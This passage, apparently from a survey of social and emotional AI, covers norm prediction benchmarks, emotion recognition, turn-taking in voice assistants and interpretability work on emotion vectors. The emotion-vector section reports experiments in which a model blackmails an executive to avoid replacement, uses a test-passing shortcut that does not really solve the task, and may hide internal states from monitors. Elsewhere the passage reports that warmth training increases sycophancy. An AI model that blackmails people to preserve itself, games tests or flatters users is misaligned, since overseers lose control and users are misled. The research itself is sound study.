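In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to produce 555 cases, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They also had 555 American participants, who each rated 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average rating by 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

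The comparison favours the models because they were asked to estimate the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared standard is. This is partly true, but someone who dislikes dogs in bars may give a low rating despite knowing that most people don't mind them, and so count as inaccurate. A fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

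The models tended to err in the same direction. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. GPT-4.5 estimated an average rating of 2.7, while the actual average was 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people pictured a congregation reading hymns or prayers, while the models treated reading as a private activity during the service. All four models also underestimated how appropriate people find mumbling at the movies, perhaps because mumbling usually seems like a fault, although in a cinema it disturbs others less than talking does.

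An average can also hide disagreement. A rating of 4.5 may mean that everyone gave a middling rating, or that half the participants chose 0 and the other half 9. In the second case, an agent can predict the average perfectly and still offend half the people present, whatever it does. High accuracy on this test therefore doesn't show that a model understands contested norms.

### Norms in other societies

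GPT-5 did well in that American test but poorly in a later one covering 90 societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings for 150 cases. The actual ratings came from more than 25,000 people, most of them students.

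All four models underestimated how much societies differ. On average, their estimates varied less than half as much across societies as the real ratings did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. For a typical case, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33.

The two studies are compatible because they test different abilities. The American test measures how well a model judges which behaviours are less acceptable than others, such as fighting at a job interview, while the second measures how well it predicts where people mind a particular behaviour more. The models made these predictions fairly well for kissing and flirting, but poorly for ordinary activities such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in what counts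 as vulgar.

Errors were larger for less developed societies, although much of this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. Asking the questions in local languages raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic survey, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

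When the prompt didn't name a society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its US estimates. But these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own answers. A user who doesn't mention where she lives may therefore get advice based on a model's idea of America.

### Following a norm that nobody mentions

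Written descriptions like these specify which action to judge, but a robot first has to notice that its situation involves a norm. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short videos filmed from one person's point of view, asking what that person should do next. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, so helping conflicts with staying safe. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason 54% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

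Rezaei and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the errors they examined to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. The test leaves out contested cases, because two human validators had to accept each answer and the researchers settled the validators' disagreements. *NoRA* (2026) argues that the test's multiple-choice format reveals too little about how a model reasons in a situation.

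Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether models would follow a norm while doing something else. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro ordinary goals in 550 simulated scenes, such as reaching the other side of a road. The agent could achieve each goal politely or rudely, and the instructions didn't mention the relevant norm. The models reached the goal 67.4% of the time, but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. Hints helped considerably:

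| Hint in the prompt | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The rule itself | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The models stayed out of a private room only 0.7% of the time without a hint, but 71.3% of the time when given the rule. They never washed a dish they had used unless a hint prompted them. As the hints became more explicit, fewer of the remaining failures came from missing the norm, and more came from sacrificing the norm for the goal or the goal for the norm.

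Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help. Five general norms retrieved from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A description of the relevant objects and people, with no mention of a norm, raised compliance to 67.1%. This suggests that the model had already learned many of the norms but failed to identify when they applied. The description was a strong hint, however, because its writer had already decided which details mattered. The scenes also reflect the researchers' choice of norms, and some owners might not want a robot to start washing up without being asked.

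An agent that predicted people's judgements correctly and always acted on them would still sometimes do wrong, because the ratings record only what people approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who breaks a convention of etiquette need not be acting immorally. A person can also act badly while following every local norm. Suppose a hospital robot hears a senior doctor order a dangerous dose on a ward where nobody contradicts senior doctors. The robot may correctly predict that the staff would consider an interruption inappropriate, but it should still interrupt. Scoring the robot only on how well it matched the staff's ratings would reward it for keeping quiet.

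## How agents recognise and express emotion

A hospital robot that has to interrupt a senior doctor should choose its tone according to whether he is calm, exhausted or furious. To do this, it has to recognise what he feels and express something suitable in return. Between these two steps, some agents also keep an internal state, such as a number labelled "anger", which affects what they do next.

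An agent can have any of these abilities without the others. Morris, the assistant with the grudge against the printer, expressed irritation but did not detect it in others. A call-centre program can flag an angry customer without expressing any emotion. An internal state can also change an agent's decisions without affecting the tone of its words.

### Emotion from goals and blame

The oldest way to give an agent an internal emotional state uses appraisal, the evaluation of an event against one's goals and standards. The psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins set out the version that most programmers adopted in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). They sorted 22 types of emotion by what the person is evaluating. An event that helps or harms her goals produces joy or distress, and the prospect of one produces hope or fear. An action that meets or breaks her standards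 produces pride or shame if it was hers, and admiration or reproach if it was someone else's. A third group of emotions responds to things she simply likes or dislikes. Some emotions are compounds. Anger, for example, combines distress at what happened with reproach for whoever did it. The psychologists hoped that computers could use the scheme to reason about emotions, but did not propose that computers would have them.

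W. Scott Neal Reilly implemented the scheme for the Oz characters in a program called Em, which he described in his 1996 thesis, *Believable Social and Emotional Agents*. The example below follows Em's general approach, with simplified rules and invented numbers.

Bea, a baker in an interactive story, wants to win the village bread contest. The goal has an importance of 8 out of 10, and she thinks she has a 70% chance. Then the player leans on the table and knocks her best loaf onto the floor, and she lowers her estimate to 20%.

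| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, from importance and the fall in likelihood | 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) | 4.0 |
| Fear of losing, from importance and the new chance of failure | 8 × 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Anger, if Bea holds the player three-quarters to blame | 4 × 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Anger after one minute, if it loses a fifth of its strength each minute | 3 × 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Anger after two minutes | 2.4 × 0.8 | 1.9 |

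If a gust of wind had knocked the loaf down, Bea would be just as distressed but not angry. For Ortony, Clore and Collins, her anger would also depend on whether the player had broken one of her standards. Neal Reilly's default rule for anger required only that another character was responsible for the setback, which suits characters who get angry over accidents.

In Em, anger affects a character's actions indirectly, by raising a "behavioural feature", such as aggressiveness, that the character's routines then check. If Bea becomes curt whenever her anger is above 2, she will give the player one-word answers for just under two minutes and then return to normal. Another character with the same anger might become elaborately polite. Much of a character's personality lies in this link between emotion and behaviour, because the character's author writes it.

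The agent also needs a rule for combining the anger from repeated annoyances. If the player now insults the loaf and causes a second anger of 3, simple addition gives 6, and a dozen minor annoyances would soon outweigh a catastrophe. Neal Reilly instead combined intensities logarithmically. With base 2, two angers of 3 make $\log_2(2^3 + 2^3) = 4$.

These rules make a character's feelings easy to explain, because every emotion has a recorded cause. They also require an author to list the character's goals and standards in advance and give each a weight. A language model can do some of that work. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on questions about which emotion a situation would produce. The model answered each question alone, with its earlier questions and answers in view, or after a prompt to appraise the situation.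 It did well overall, but its accuracy depended on the method.

An agent can also use appraisal rules to work out how someone else will feel. The calendar assistant can predict, without a camera or microphone, that news of the rescheduled meeting will distress its user.

### Reading faces, voices and text

Most systems recognise emotion from outward signs. Some face-reading systems measure individual muscle movements, such as a lowered brow, using a coding scheme that Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Others pass the whole image to a neural network trained on photographs with labels such as "angry" or "sad". Voice systems learn in a similar way from pitch, loudness, pace and tone, and text systems learn from the words.

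Emotion recognition systems usually learn from labels given by onlookers, who don't know what the person felt. The system therefore learns to predict what onlookers would call an expression. If onlookers tend to mistake concentration for anger, the system will too, and its developers will count the mistake as a correct answer.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made the broadest case against reading feelings from faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They asked whether people reliably make a certain face when they feel a certain emotion, whether they make that face only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. In the studies they reviewed, adults scowled less than about a third of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or when someone tells a bad joke. Much of the apparent evidence for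 universal expressions came from experiments that had participants match posed photographs to a short list of emotion words, which makes agreement more likely. In a 2016 study by Carlos Crivelli and colleagues, many Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful as a threat.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that someone is angry 10% of the time, scowls on 30% of those occasions, and scowls 5% of the rest of the time. When she scowls, the chance that she is angry is

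$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = 40\%$$

An agent that treated a woman's every scowl as anger would be wrong more often than right, and it would miss 70% of the times she was angry. But if it knows that somebody has just scratched her car, and so puts the chance that she is angry at 60% before looking at her face, a scowl raises that chance to 90%.

Barrett's critics reply that six stereotyped poses were always a poor test. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others argue that people express many more kinds of emotion, often mixed, through the face, voice and body together. In 2021 Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to analyse 6 million online videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar settings around the world, with about 70% of the pattern shared across 12 regions. This is good evidence that expressions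 are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the study linked expressions to occasions such as weddings and firework displays without asking the people in the videos what they felt.

On both views, a face can be a useful clue to emotion, particularly in context, but neither view justifies a product that reports an emotion as fact from a single frame of video. The European Union restricts such products partly because of doubts about their validity.

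Accuracy also falls outside the laboratory. Damien Dupré and colleagues (2020) tested eight commercial classifiers on 937 videos of faces, and the classifiers identified the intended emotion in 48% to 62% of them. The best two came close to human observers on posed expressions, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones. On AffectNet, a large set of web photographs, systems published up to 2024 chose the labelled emotion from seven options about two-thirds of the time. Two people labelling the same AffectNet images agreed on only about 61% of them. Systems passed 90% on RAF-DB, another web collection, but around 40 people had labelled each of its images, which makes the labels more reliable.

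Emotion is even harder to recognise in natural speech. In a 2025 competition to classify podcast recordings into eight emotion categories, a system with an average score of just over 0.4 out of 1 ranked near the top. All these scores measure agreement with labels, so the systems could be less accurate about what the speakers felt.

### What emotional-intelligence tests measure

Language models do much better when the situation is described in words. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. The questions describe a situation and ask what someone in it probably feels or how best to deal with the feeling. The models, which included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

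The models' training data may have included these tests, as with the false-belief stories. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test, then gave the old and new versions to 467 people. The two versions were equally difficult and differed only slightly in qualities such as clarity and realism. Writing a working test requires more than recalling an answer key, although a model trained on many tests could still follow their patterns closely.

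The result also depends on the test. In 2024 Sahand Sabour and colleagues introduced EmoBench, a benchmark of 400 new questions, many of them about mixed feelings or hidden causes. The models of the time scored well below the average person. Those models and the ones Schlegel tested are now old, and a current model would probably score higher on both tests.

A higher score on a multiple-choice test would not show that a model can recognise emotion in conversation. The test question states the relevant facts, indicates that emotion is the subject and includes the right answer among the options, whereas a user may just type "fine, whatever". The correct answers also come from experts or from what most people say, so a model can score well by knowing the typical reaction, just as it can predict the average rating of a social norm. The gap described earlier between answering questions about beliefs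 and acting on them suggests that developers should test emotional skills in conversation too.

### Whether people feel heard

Another way to judge an agent's response is to ask the person who receives it, as Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak did in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). Participants described a difficult situation they were facing and received a reply from either Bing Chat or another person. The researchers varied the label independently of the real source, so some participants read an AI reply labelled as human and others read a human reply labelled as AI.

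The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, and they identified participants' emotions more accurately. But participants felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. In a follow-up, independent raters judged that the AI gave more emotional support, while the human repliers more often moved on to practical suggestions. Those repliers were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show how the AI compares with a close friend or a therapist.

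In nine experiments with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human, rather than an AI, had written them. The difference was largest for replies in which the writer claimed to share the person's feelings or care about the person. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected, without being prompted, that the supposedly human writer had used AI.

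People may react differently when they judge replies meant for someone else. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare written replies to other people's troubles. The judges rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, and still preferred them when they knew which replies came from AI. However, they were judging the wording of replies to strangers, which is different from wanting someone to care about you.

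Readers who value a sympathetic message less once it is labelled as AI-written are not necessarily prejudiced. A message from a person also shows that somebody spent time on it and may remember the problem next week. A reader who learns that no person wrote it loses something real, even if the wording is identical. The experiments mostly test single replies, so they provide little evidence about people who confide in a system every night, some of whom come to depend on it.

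### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Bea's anger is a number that an author can look up. A language model has no such number, but researchers can look for something comparable in its activations, as others have done for its estimates of the user. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

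They began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. The researchers recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

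Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, and $v_e$ is its "emotion vector". They then removed directions that also varied a lot in emotionally neutral conversations, since those were probably unrelated to emotion.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. A message about a dog's death activated the "sad" vector even though it didn't mention sadness. In a sentence about taking a painkiller for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous altered the activations. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main differences among the vectors corresponded to how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe human emotion.

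To test whether the vectors also affected behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's activations, or subtracted them, as it ran. In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

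Two further experiments put the model under pressure. In the first, it played an email assistant at a fictional company that was about to replace it, and it had discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the second, it had to write code that added up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could, but it could pass the tests with a shortcut that worked only for evenly spaced numbers. The table shows how often it blackmailed the executive or used the shortcut.

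| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model. The final version didn't blackmail anyone, because it readily recognised the scenario as a test. The figures therefore don't estimate how the released product behaves.

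Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effects did not come from bad moods in general. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and could no longer use it as a threat.

Subtracting "calm" left obvious traces in the model's written reasoning, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" in the programming task led to more cheating with no visible sign of emotion, so a developer who monitored only the text would have missed it. For the same reason, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to stop expressing negative emotion might teach it to hide the underlying state.

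Other work supports the method of using emotion vectors to change a model's behaviour. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from a model's processing of images, then added them while the same model judged which emotion an image showed. The matching emotion became more likely and the competing ones less likely on average. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect, which suggests that it does not result from just any disturbance to the model. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) uses similar vectors to control how strongly generated text expresses an emotion. Researchers can therefore influence how models recognise emotion, express it and make decisions, but it is unclear how far the same internal features drive all three.

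None of this settles whether a language model feels anything. The stories in the experiment were about characters, and a model needs a working concept of fear to predict what a frightened character will do next. The concept's effect on behaviour doesn't settle the question either, since Bea's anger number makes her curt and nobody supposes that she feels angry.

These vectors also differ from human emotions. The same ones respond to the feelings of the user, the assistant and anyone in a story, with no sign of a special set for the assistant. They mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model also has no heartbeat or hormones. These differences don't prove that the model feels nothing, because people disagree about whether feeling requires a body or a lasting state, and a model can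 retrieve earlier parts of a conversation without storing a mood. The researchers use "functional emotions" to mean only the influence on behaviour, which is what their experiments measured.

### What warmth costs

The same vectors also changed how readily the model agreed with users. One test message came from someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters. The unaltered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations. With the "loving" vector added, it praised the painter's intuition and called the ability a gift. Across the tests, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while subtracting them made the replies harsher.

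In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found a similar trade-off through ordinary training. They took 3,667 message pairs from real chatbot conversations and had each chatbot reply rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the results. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured whether the models' text seemed more likely to follow "The friend said" or "The stranger said".

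The original and warm models answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgements. The warm models' error rates were higher on every topic, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

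The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, or a mistaken belief, as in asking for the capital of France and suggesting London.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference to the gap. A warm model is therefore a greater risk to a sad user than to a cheerful one, and the sad user may also be less inclined to check its answer.

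Several controls make it unlikely that the training simply damaged the models. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm models gave shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. The most informative control used the same conversations to train two of the models to be cold. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. A written instruction to be warm, without further training, also increased those two models' errors, though less consistently.

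Making chatbots warmer increased their errors on plain questions by about 7 percentage points on average across models and topics. That is substantial for systems that had previously made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The most widely circulated figures are larger. When the study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate" and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The 30% is the top of a range.

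The study tested one way of making models warmer, on models from 2024. Training on replies rewritten to sound kinder may have taught the models to endorse what users say as well as to comfort them. A company with more data and more careful training might be able to teach a model to comfort users without endorsing what they say. Anthropic's experiments come closest to an independent replication. They used another method on a newer model and also found a link between affection and agreement, but they measured sycophancy, not general accuracy.

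Warmth does not have to cause errors, since people can be kind and still tell a friend that he is wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to disagree warmly, as a trusted adviser would. Developers will need different tests to check whether this training works. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics showed almost no difference between the warm models and the originals, because they do not include users who are sad, mistaken and hoping for agreement.

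## How assistants converse through speech and gesture

A kind reply can sound reluctant if it comes too late. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the usual gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds (ms). Gaps of 700 ms or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers. In one phone call they quote, a caller asks whether the other man will be in his office on Monday, then answers "Probably not" himself after two seconds of silence.

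### Predicting the end of a turn

People can't plan a reply in a fifth of a second. They need 600 to 1,200 ms to start naming a picture and about 1,500 ms to start a simple sentence describing one, according to *Breathing for answering*. Waiting for silence would be too slow even with answers prepared. Some consonants contain nearly 200 ms of silence, so a listener needs about that long to tell that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between two prepared answers takes another 350 ms, for a total of 550 ms. In the recordings that Levinson and Torreira discuss, 70% to 82% of replies start within 500 ms. Listeners must therefore predict how a turn will end and prepare their reply while the other person is still talking.

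The comparison is rough. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* notes that naming pictures in a laboratory is unlike conversation, where many turns open with a filler that takes little planning. But *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages in which the average gap between turns was even shorter, at 59 ms.

Grammar, intonation and meaning help listeners predict when a speaker will finish. After hearing "If you move the meeting", they expect a second clause, however long the speaker pauses. Silence is a much poorer guide. For *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors. The median pause within one person's turn was 510 ms, longer than the median gap of 380 ms between speakers when they didn't overlap.

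### One request through a cascaded system

The older kind of voice assistant, called a cascaded system, runs several programs in sequence. When the calendar assistant's user asks, "Can you move my half-past-five to Friday?", one program detects that she has stopped speaking, a second transcribes her words, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The times below are invented.

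| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait long enough to be sure she has finished | 600 ms |
| Complete the transcript | 100 ms |
| Generate the first few words of the reply | 400 ms |
| Synthesise the first sound | 200 ms |
| Send sound to the server and back | 100 ms |
| Total | 1,400 ms |

She waits seven times as long for a reply as she would with a person, and twice as long as the gap that suggests reluctance. A faster language model could shorten the wait by at most 400 ms. Halving the silence the assistant waits for before replying would save 300 ms, but it would then interrupt her whenever she paused for half a second. If she stopped after "half-past-five" to think about which day she wanted, the assistant would reply before she had finished her question.

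The transcript also loses her tone, so the language model receives the same "That's fine" whether she is pleased or furious. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an engineering account from OpenAI, describes an intermediate design that solved only this problem. A single model took in and produced sound directly, which preserved tone, but a separate turn detector still controlled when it could start speaking. The assistant cut the user off when the detector guessed too early and seemed slow when it guessed too late.

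### Voice activity projection

A better detector predicts the next moments of the conversation, as human listeners do. Voice activity projection, which Erik Ekstedt and Gabriel Skantze introduced in 2022, uses the audio so far from both speakers to predict who will be talking over the next two seconds. It divides those two seconds into four intervals and treats each speaker as either talking or silent in each one. This gives eight yes-or-no values, or $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns, and the model assigns each pattern a probability. Nobody has to label the training recordings by hand, because the next two seconds of each recording show who spoke.

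To decide whether the turn is about to change hands, the system adds up the probabilities of the relevant patterns:

$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{P(\text{only the listener talks})}{P(\text{only the listener talks}) + P(\text{only the current speaker talks})}$$

Suppose that after the user says "Can you move my half-past-five", patterns in which she carries on have a total probability of 60%, and patterns in which the assistant takes over have 15%. The rest belongs to other patterns, such as both talking at once or the listener making a brief sound while the speaker continues. Leaving those out, the chance of a change of speaker is $15/75$, or 20%, so the assistant keeps quiet even if she pauses. After "to Friday?" the totals might be 10% and 70%, which gives 88%, so the assistant can start its reply at once.

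*Real-time and Continuous Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* (2024) showed that voice activity projection can run in real time on an ordinary processor. *Voice Activity Projection Model with Multimodal Encoders* (2025) reports that the method can be improved by adding camera data on gaze, facial movement, head position and upper-body position to the sound, and that facial movement helped most. The method predicts only when to speak, so another program has to choose the words.

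### Listening and talking at once

A full-duplex model handles timing and words together. The best-known early example is Moshi, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) calls it the first open-source dialogue system of its kind to take in and produce speech in real time.

Moshi converts sound into 80 ms frames. For every frame, it takes in the latest sound from the user and from itself, then predicts the next fragment of text it will say, followed by its own next frame of sound. That frame may contain speech, silence or a murmur of agreement. Because Moshi produces a frame at every step, it doesn't need a detector for the end of the user's turn. The predicted text, which its developers called an "inner monologue", makes Moshi's speech more coherent. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Moshi's delay as 160 ms in theory and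 about 200 ms in practice.

Moshi had about 7 billion parameters and much less knowledge than the largest text models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-Live, which took over voice conversation in ChatGPT in July 2026, gets around that limit with a second model. Its full-duplex voice model keeps the conversation going and passes difficult questions to a larger model in the background. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the voice model chooses many times a second whether to talk, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, people preferred GPT-Live to the previous voice mode in 75.7% of comparisons. Earlier that year, Nvidia released PersonaPlex, an open full-duplex model.

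ChatGPT still displays a GPT-Live conversation as separate messages, and some of its safety systems need it divided into turns too. A server therefore has to work out afterwards who was speaking when. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server treats the newest message as provisional until one speaker has been talking for long enough, and that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant shouldn't necessarily become a separate message.

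### How well systems take turns

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems on their recordings in a project led by the voice company Sesame. They counted how many ends of turns each system detected and how many mid-turn pauses it mistook for ends.

| System | Ends detected | Pauses mistaken for ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, using silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
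| OpenAI Realtime, also using wording | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

Voice activity projection offered the best balance, but no system came close to people, who started speaking a median of 151 ms before the other person had finished in smooth changes of speaker. The delays are not strictly comparable, because Gemini and Moshi had to produce an audible reply, and Gemini's had to cross a network, while the detectors only had to register a decision. Jiang and colleagues also trained some of the research systems on similar conversations but tested the commercial ones as they were. Moshi scored low partly because it tended to fall silent as a session went on.

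Interruptions are harder to detect than the ends of turns, because people make many sounds while someone else is talking. Most of these are backchannels, short listener signals such as "mm-hm" and "yeah" that encourage the speaker to continue. In its first few hundred milliseconds, a "yeah" that means "go on" can sound just like one that interrupts to take the turn, as in "Yeah, but that's the wrong Friday."

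OpenAI's silence-based detector recognised 99% of interruptions, with a median delay of 184 ms, but it also reacted to 46% of listener signals and background noises. An assistant built on it would keep stopping for people who were only agreeing with it. Voice activity projection recognised 94.5% of interruptions and reacted to only 11% of the other sounds, but took almost a second. That may be quick enough, because people in the recordings who lost their turn to an interruption kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds before they gave way. Every system that could detect interruptions made more false detections in casual chat than in arguments, since people chatting produce more listener signals.

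Full-Duplex-Bench, the most widely used test of full-duplex models, plays them recorded or synthetic speech. Its first version has 727 clips, according to *DiffuPlex* (2026), and measures how often a model takes the turn. A good model takes the turn when the user finishes or interrupts, and stays quiet when the user only pauses. These goals conflict, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that never stopped talking would have a perfect score for taking turns. In *D2* (2026), a model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni took 99.2% of the turns it should have, after half a second on average, but waited correctly through only 21.3% of synthetic pauses. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, waited through 72.2% of them but took an average of 5.6 seconds to reply.

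A later version, 1.5, tests how the model responds when someone speaks over it. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) explains that the model should stop and respond if the user interrupts, but carry on if she only gives a listener signal. The 498 examples also include background speech and the user's remarks to somebody else.

Most of these tests predate GPT-Live's release to developers. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that, in the company's own comparison, the model scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than its previous voice model for developers.

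Producing listener signals, such as "mm-hm", is difficult too. In *Context Spanning* (2026), a model trained to give more of them also took the turn by mistake more often. Full-Duplex-Bench scores how often a model gives these signals and how closely their timing matches that of human listeners. *Instruct-FD* (2026) argues that this rewards matching one reference pattern, although a speaker might want a quieter or more talkative listener. The score also doesn't measure whether the model has understood anything. People use "mm-hm" as part of grounding, but a model can learn to say it at the right moments from rhythm alone. OpenAI presents these signals as a way for users to know that ChatGPT is following along, and appearing attentive in this way may also strengthen people's attachment to a voice.

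### Gestures from rules

People also use their hands when they talk. The psychologist David McNeill's 1992 classification of these gestures is still the usual starting point. Beats are small movements in time with the speech. Iconic gestures show the shape or motion of something, such as hands held close together for a small box. Metaphoric gestures do the same for an abstract idea, as when someone weighs two options in her palms. Deictic gestures point. Emblems, such as the thumbs-up, have a conventional meaning and can replace words.

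In the 1990s Justine Cassell and her colleagues began building embodied conversational agents, on-screen characters that combine speech, gaze and gesture as people do in conversation. One of them, Rea, was a life-sized virtual estate agent that showed visitors around virtual houses. Cameras tracked the visitor's movements, and if the visitor started to gesture while Rea was speaking, the software treated the gesture as a request to speak and let the visitor interrupt.

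In 2001 Cassell, Hannes Vilhjálmsson and Timothy Bickmore published BEAT, the Behavior Expression Animation Toolkit, which generated a character's movements from any typed sentence. Suppose the sentence is "Your meeting has moved to the tiny room upstairs." BEAT first separates what the listener already knows about, the meeting, from what is new, the tiny room. It also looks up the objects and actions in a small database. It then uses a set of rules to propose movements. The character might glance away during the familiar part, look back at the listener for the new part, raise its eyebrows, make a beat gesture on "room" and hold its hands close together on "tiny".

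Some gestures conflict because the same hands can't make two at once, so filters discard the less important ones. Finally, the program gets the timing of each word from the speech synthesiser and schedules the movements to match. If a gesture accompanies the word "tiny" and that word starts 1.1 seconds into the sentence, the hands have to start rising before then.

Like the appraisal rules behind Bea's anger, BEAT's rules are easy to trace but take work to write. For example, the character won't bring its hands together unless someone records in the database that the room is unusually small.

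### Gestures from recordings

Current systems learn from recordings that capture people's speech and movements together. Many use diffusion, in which a neural network learns to use the matching speech to remove random noise added to a recorded movement. To animate a new sentence, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of joint positions remains.

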